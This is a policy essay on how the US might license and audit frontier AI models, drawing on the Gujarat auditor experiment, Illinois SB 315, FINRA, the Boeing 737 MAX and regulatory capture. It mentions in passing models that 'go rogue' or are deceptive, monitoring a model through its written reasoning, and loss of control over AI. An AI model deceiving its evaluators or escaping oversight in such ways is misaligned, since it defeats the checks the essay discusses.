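Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections, so from January they will choose which bills get hearings and votes. They will still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In June the White House was sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Some Republicans have gone further than the White House. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce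 Committee until January, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). An emergency power to halt a model therefore has support in both parties, but so far only a Democrat has sponsored a requirement for approval before every release.

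## Can private auditors or an industry body do the regulator's work?

The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would both leave model testing to private organisations. That could ease the shortage of government testers. A private body can offer a specialist $400,000 without waiting for Congress, hire more staff when several developers release models at once, and concentrate on one subject, such as biological weapons. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that industry fees could pay for testers and computing power, so the work would not depend on annual budgets.

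Private inspection has sometimes worked. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reports, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations helped improve American nuclear plants, though it needed the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But officials who hand over testing risk losing the ability to judge whether the testers are doing it well.

### Approving the verifiers

Somebody has to decide who may act as an independent verification organisation. A regulator could examine each applicant's staff, methods and finances before approving it, and withdraw approval from any that did poor work. If it approved several, they would compete for developers' business, which could improve their methods but could also reward the most lenient organisations, so the regulator would have to compare their results.

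A certificate can cover a model or a company's procedures. A certificate for a model goes out of date when the developer retrains it. A certificate for procedures lasts longer, but a company can fully comply with procedures that are weak.

The law must also settle who pays if a certified model causes harm. An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The defence would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but if a verifier made a mistake, the people harmed would have borne the cost.

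Verifiers can face lawsuits too. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and the company hid the evidence until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court held TÜV liable for negligence. An AI verifier with no liability would have less reason to be careful. One liable for the full cost of a catastrophe probably could not buy insurance, so legislators would need to cap its liability.

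### Should a company pay its own auditor?

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the board, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

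The experiment covered 473 plants. A control group of 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, was enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning the plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid the most accurate auditors more.

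Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. Plants in the control group paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper one usually cost, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

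The reforms made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly under the new rules, which suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment does not show what changing the source of payment would achieve alone. They argue that each part depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks.

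An AI regulator could copy the whole Gujarat scheme by charging developers a levy, assigning auditors and paying a second team to repeat some of the tests. California's proposed ASSURE Act would adopt one part of this by having the state assign the evaluators. The repeat tests would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where two competent engineers sampling the same chimney should get similar numbers. Two competent AI evaluation teams could disagree in good faith about whether a model is deceptive.

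### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its House of Representatives passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in July 2026. Audits begin in 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that the Gujarat reformers removed.

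| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Can the fee depend on the result? | Yes, in practice | Only on accuracy | No |
| Who repeats the work | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody routinely |

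The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it requires the auditor to have experience with specialists in frontier AI safety. But an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

The audit also has a narrow purpose. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it covers the developer's compliance with the act and the developer's internal controls. If Alder's safety framework promised only a weak test for biological dangers and Alder ran that test, the auditor could truthfully report that Alder had complied. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but Alder can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

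Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can request the report, but the developer can redact that copy too. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

### Are there enough auditors?

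MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gave the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The accord's signatories have less time, since they promised to engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026. There is no official register of qualified AI auditors. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale.

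As a rough estimate of the staff needed, suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and six specialists spend two months on each model. That would take 40 people full-time. If five people also spent three months a year auditing each developer's procedures, the total would be about 53, roughly half of UK AISI's technical staff in 2025.

An AI auditing field that small might consist of only two or three firms, which would make it hard for a regulator to punish any of them. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms remained to audit most big American companies. In 2005, prosecutors chose not to put one of them, KPMG, on trial over illegal tax shelters, partly because a conviction might have destroyed it.

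### An industry body like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American stockbroking firms. Any firm that deals with the public must normally join, and members' fees provide most of its income. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally has to approve FINRA's rules, and a firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

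The idea of a similar body for AI spread quickly in 2026. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposed one in April, and Google published its own version in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded body that would test models up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but passing the review would later become a condition of release in the United States, so the body would in effect issue licences.

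Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House was reviewing the plan. The SEC would be an odd choice of supervisor, since its staff know about markets, not cyberattacks or pathogens.

Nguyen and colleagues think such a body could work, but they compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for flattering credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They set several conditions:

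- Money from outside the industry should pay for writing the safety standards. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, while institutions with a record of serving the public ran the evaluations.
- Companies should commit several years of funding and access to their models together, including models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.
- The body should decide before its first classified finding what it will publish, what it will tell only the developer and what it will keep secret. Its access to every developer's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies.
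- It should offer evaluators stable careers and have rules on conflicts of interest, so that the job is not just a step towards working for a developer.
- It should certify procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single test of a single model, and admit that its early results are provisional.
- Allied governments and public interest groups should have seats, and the body should also assess effects on matters such as privacy.

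The funding condition is probably the most important, because an AI body would have far fewer members than FINRA. Six developers splitting IFP's $84 million budget for an equipped CAISI equally would each pay $14 million, and the body would lose a sixth of its income if one left. No single stockbroker has that much influence over FINRA. Compulsory membership would help but would require a statute. Starting with voluntary membership would be easier, because most large developers already belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Lawfare.

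FINRA's record is mixed. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned its predecessor about the financier Allen Stanford, whose $7 billion fraud continued until 2009. The SEC, a government agency, had warnings too and was also slow to act.

FINRA also faces constitutional objections. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which often litigates for business interests, argues that FINRA enforces federal law without properly appointed officers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that Congress cannot simply copy FINRA for AI, because writing rules, inspecting companies and punishing them raise different legal problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The ruling is another reason to leave the final decision on a model to government officials.

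### What Boeing's employees did not tell the FAA

A regulator can also delegate work to a company's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify American aircraft designs, has done this for more than half a century. Under its current programme, some employees paid by the manufacturer check designs on the agency's behalf. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. Officials meant to delegate routine checks so they could concentrate on new and critical features.

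The larger engines on Boeing's 737 MAX affected the plane's stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

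In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

In 2013 Boeing decided to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new could raise costs and lead to more scrutiny and pilot training. One representative agreed. In 2016 another asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, but did not raise the concern with the FAA. Not all of these omissions broke the FAA's rules.

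Boeing also made MCAS more aggressive during development without fully updating the certification documents. It left the system out of the pilots' manual, so the FAA officials who assessed training did not fully understand it.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same sequence brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

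The committee blamed excessive delegation, among other failures. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure". But experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities wrote in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays closely involved. In this case the FAA had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with important parts of the design. The agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate.

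The experts' explanation fits the wider record better. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the FAA was delegating most certification work. Delegation failed when officials did not recognise the importance of a new feature.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can steer an aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with these employees can face fines. Before delegating checks on a new critical feature, the agency must review the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also authorised money for more specialists.

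These changes did not solve every problem at Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories, and the agency's head admitted that its approach had been too hands-off.

An AI regulator that relied on developers' employees would get well-informed testers at little cost. But frontier models gain new abilities more often than aircraft gain new control systems, so routine work would be harder to separate from work that officials should do themselves. The testers might also own shares in the developer worth more than their salaries, and a delayed launch could reduce their value.

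### What expertise must stay in government?

After the 737 MAX crashes, international experts recommended that the FAA employ enough experienced engineers that it would never have to delegate a task for lack of them. An AI regulator also needs enough expert staff to choose which tasks to delegate. They must understand new models well enough to notice an unfamiliar danger, take that part of the testing back from private auditors, and decide what evidence would be convincing. They must also run the classified tests that private auditors cannot.

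The regulator should also be able to repeat some of the auditors' work. If it rechecked 20% of the 40 reviews in the earlier example, the same share that the researchers rechecked in Gujarat, it would examine eight models a year. With six specialists working for two months on each, that would occupy eight people full-time, more than a third of the staff that CAISI's 2026 appropriation would support.

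Those eight people would need to be at least as skilled as the auditors, and they would need access to the models and the auditors' raw results. Delegation can therefore reduce the number of testers a government employs, but not the skill they need. Illinois has not yet provided for such staff or access. Under SB 315's audit clause, officials receive a report that the developer may redact, and the state does not have to hire anyone who could repeat the audit.

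## How could a licensing body stay independent of companies and politicians?

Skilled government testers are of little use if they cannot report unwelcome results. Developers and politicians may both want to stop them from reporting these, and licensing gives both a stronger motive to interfere, because anyone who can influence the licensing body can keep a competitor's model off the market.

### Does licensing protect large firms?

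In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that companies often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new rivals. He concluded that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants, and that the rules mainly serve it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the article became the classic statement of regulatory capture, although it never used the phrase. Between 1950 and 1974, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the airline industry, and it granted none.

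Critics of AI licensing expect something similar, partly because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of a pre-release review much more easily than a start-up can. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) makes the same point about the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which Google's chief executive has praised as a template for AI rules. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg measured the GDPR's effect on the companies that supply websites with tracking and advertising tools. Websites dropped 15% of their suppliers, mostly small ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were strictest.

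Rules can also favour the methods that large companies already use. If a licence required developers to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, a start-up with a safer design that produced no such text could not comply. Lyons adds that companies compete in fewer ways when they must all standardise their products to get a licence.

Guha and colleagues consider licensing especially prone to capture. They cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will require licences for health care jobs. They also point to the cost of bringing a new drug to the American market, a median of $1.1 billion in one study. Much of this pays for trials that show whether the drug works, so the cost is not simply a barrier. Guha and colleagues also cite studies in which licensing improved the quality of previously unregulated health care.

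Some critics question the motives of companies that ask for regulation. Lyons accepts that Sam Altman's safety concerns are genuine, but quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But a rule can help a company and still protect the public. Large developers have also lobbied against rules that would apply to them. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Google and Microsoft pressed the EU to regulate the businesses that use general-purpose models instead of the companies that build them.

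### When does capture happen?

Stigler's theory explains some regulators much better than others. ProMarket (2021) points out that industries have opposed too many new regulations for the theory to explain how regulation usually begins. The theory also doesn't explain well why regulation ends. For example, Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 even though most large airlines objected.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that capture is most likely when a few companies gain a lot from a rule and the public bears the cost in amounts too small to notice, such as slightly higher air fares. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials and a few firms hold most of the resources. All of this is true of frontier AI.

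Groups other than developers might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, health care providers and educators, among others. These groups would probably press officials to refuse or restrict models, so a captured regulator could still be strict.

An honest agency can also favour incumbents. In 2004 Daniel Carpenter used a mathematical model of product approval to show that early entrants can win faster approval than later ones even if nobody lobbies. An AI authority that had already reviewed five of Alder's models would understand the sixth more quickly than a newcomer's first. The authority could publish its review times for new and established developers so that outsiders could see the size of this advantage.

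### Can a licence spare small companies?

Supporters of licensing usually reply that a high threshold would exempt small firms. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at the chip speed used earlier to check Alder's training run. At $2 an hour, the computing alone would cost about $140 million, and a licence application costing $10 million would add 7% to that. But if computing became 75% cheaper and the threshold stayed the same, the application would add 29%, and many more companies could afford to train a model that needed a licence. Legislators would therefore have to keep raising the threshold or charge small developers less.

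Published criteria would help too, because a start-up could design its model to meet them without hiring former officials to find out what reviewers want. If the authority also gave away its testing software, smaller companies would not have to build their own.

Having no published rules can also favour incumbents. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and supplies it with computing power, but it also develops its own models. Few start-ups could get a cabinet member's attention. Lyons would prefer no licensing at all, leaving developers to police themselves and courts to punish the harm they cause. That would probably be better for start-ups than either system, provided officials did not step in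 informally whenever a model alarmed them.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Many AI testers could earn several times more at the companies they examine. Movement between a regulator and its industry, known as the revolving door, does not always make officials lenient. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues studied 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. Their results mostly suggested that lawyers who later joined private law firms had enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. They also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

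Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found in 2014 that more American bank regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict. This is easier to explain if banks wanted people who understood demanding rules than if they were rewarding leniency. But hiring for that expertise could give officials a reason to make the rules complicated.

Patent examiners are a more worrying case. Tabakovic and Wollmann reported in 2018 that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the resulting patents were of lower quality.

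AI testers probably have more in common with the patent examiners than with the lawyers. The lawyers worked on public cases, and their future employers were mostly law firms, not the companies they had accused. A tester makes technical judgements that few outsiders can check, and might hope to work for a developer that benefits from them. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a tester who offended two of them would also lose the chance of getting a large share of the best-paid jobs in the field.

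### Who can dismiss the regulators?

Congress used to protect some regulators by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any such reason. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

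On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it on the president's behalf. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners from removal. The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had relied on independent agencies for more than a century.

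The ruling almost certainly applies to a federal AI licensing commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency uses executive power when it makes rules for private companies, decides cases about them or sues them for the government. A licensing body would do all three, so the president could dismiss its members at will, as he had already dismissed an NRC commissioner. The current federal bills would put their regulators inside the Commerce Department, where they would answer to the president anyway. The ruling mainly prevents Congress from creating a more independent commission instead.

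On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court voted five to four to preserve the Federal Reserve's protection. The law firm Paul Weiss explains that the majority relied on the Federal Reserve's resemblance to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress had kept free of presidential control. An AI regulator has no comparable historical predecessor.

The court did, however, let stand the idea that an agency with "no part of the executive power" need not follow the general rule. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of a body that only tested models and published the results, while officials under the president decided whether to license the models. No court has ruled on such an arrangement, and the body probably could not have legal power to demand access to models.

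The ruling does not bind the states, so California could give its own AI commissioners protected terms. The EU AI Office and UK AISI are also open to political pressure, because the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, and UK AISI is part of a ministry.

### Who decides what testers may publish?

A government can also weaken a testing body without dismissing anyone. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the president's new order. The report, relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, linked the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could continue testing and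 share its results within the government.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the administration's security work but asked it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

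Congress was asking about the missing reports by August, and they had not resumed by 8 November, according to ABC News. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Outsiders would find such changes hard to detect without published results. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also withheld key documents about its unpublished review framework, despite agreeing in September to settle a freedom-of-information lawsuit over them.

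A testing body has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals. But CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's safeguards with those of American models without telling anyone how to carry out an attack. A statute could require the testing body to publish each model's overall result by a fixed date and let a named official withhold dangerous details after recording the reason.

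### Could a government misuse the power to approve models?

Licences have given politicians a way to threaten companies before. In September 1972, President Nixon said on tape that the *Washington Post* would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. Within months, challengers including associates of Nixon contested the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept the licences but spent more than $1 million on legal costs.

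Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration raises similar fears. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or spying on Americans. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions. The digital rights group EFF calls them unconstitutional retaliation and says export controls are "uniquely susceptible to abuse". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds a plausible legal basis for the June controls on Anthropic's models, but notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable cyber skills. House members from both parties asked whether other companies should expect the same treatment (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*).

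The evidence on whether the June controls were a punishment is mixed. Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix a serious weakness or withdraw the model. Officials also asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, to restrict its next model, and they soon lifted the controls on Anthropic. But the government published neither its evidence nor the standard it had applied, so outsiders could not tell whether it had acted for security reasons or out of a grudge.

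Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress describes what a less scrupulous government could do in secret. It could give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" and exclude the Democrats. It could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. It could also require political changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. Conner gives no evidence that any of this has happened, but such abuses would be difficult to discover if the review were secret.

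One way to protect a licensing body's independence is to limit its grounds for refusing a license. Two days before the government restricted Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a power to block models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* would limit that power to the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. Officials could still invent a security reason for a political decision, but they would have to support it with evidence about the model.

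### Fixed terms and several commissioners

After *Slaughter*, a fixed term no longer guarantees that a federal commissioner will serve all of it. Fixed terms still encourage a new president to leave existing commissioners in place, and the Senate must normally approve any permanent replacement.

If a commission has several members from both parties, someone is more likely to object publicly to a bad decision, unless the president dismisses all the members from the other party. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. If an AI commission could not act without members of both parties, a president who dismissed the opposition's members would also prevent the commission from acting.

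That would be a drastic safeguard for a licensing body. The Federal Election Commission cannot punish anyone when it has too few members, but an AI commission in that position could not approve anything, so every new frontier model would have to wait. The Senate could cause the same problem by refusing to confirm nominees. Congress could let career staff approve routine applications during a shortage of members and reserve refusals and disputed cases for the full commission.

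### Fees and cooling-off periods

Fees protect a regulator from Congress's annual budget disputes, but its own leaders can still limit its funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also gets its money outside the annual budget process, from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the time being.

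Fees can also make officials dependent on the companies they regulate, as critics of the FDA's negotiated user fees have long argued. A levy set by a formula in the statute would reduce that risk, because no developer could negotiate its share or withhold payment after losing a case.

Cooling-off periods keep regulators from moving straight into jobs at the companies they oversaw. Federal law already bars a bank's senior examiners from working for that bank for a year after they leave the regulator. But such rules can discourage good applicants. Law and Long found in 2011 that utility commissioners in states with revolving-door laws were less likely to move to private employers. They also had less expertise and served shorter terms.

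A year away from the field would seriously set back an AI tester's career, and testers who had examined every leading developer would have few places left to work. The government could pay them while they waited. A year's pay for ten departing specialists, at $400,000 each, would cost $4 million, about 5% of IFP's budget for an equipped CAISI. Reviewing the leavers' recent decisions would cost even less and might catch favours that a one-year wait would only postpone.

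### Published reasons, courts and Congress

Favouritism is easiest to spot when outsiders can compare the authority's written reasons for its decisions. If it refused one company's model for failing a cyber test, it should have to explain why it approved a rival's model with a similar score. Journalists, competitors and judges could check these reasons, though the reasons cannot prove that officials were honest.

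Judges can usually overturn a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary, and they sometimes check whether the agency's stated reason is the real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. An AI statute should therefore not copy the export control law, which exempts most decisions from this kind of review. But courts are slow, and a developer that expects to need approval again next year may prefer not to sue.

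Conner also wants Congress to be able to override a restriction on a model. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an agency's decision without giving the president a chance to veto the cancellation. If the president supported the restriction, an override would therefore usually need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Expiry dates avoid that difficulty. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends that AI regulations end automatically unless the government renews them, and Congress could apply the same idea to emergency orders. Officials could still order a model off the market within hours, but the order might lapse after 60 days unless they persuaded a judge, with evidence, that the model was still dangerous.
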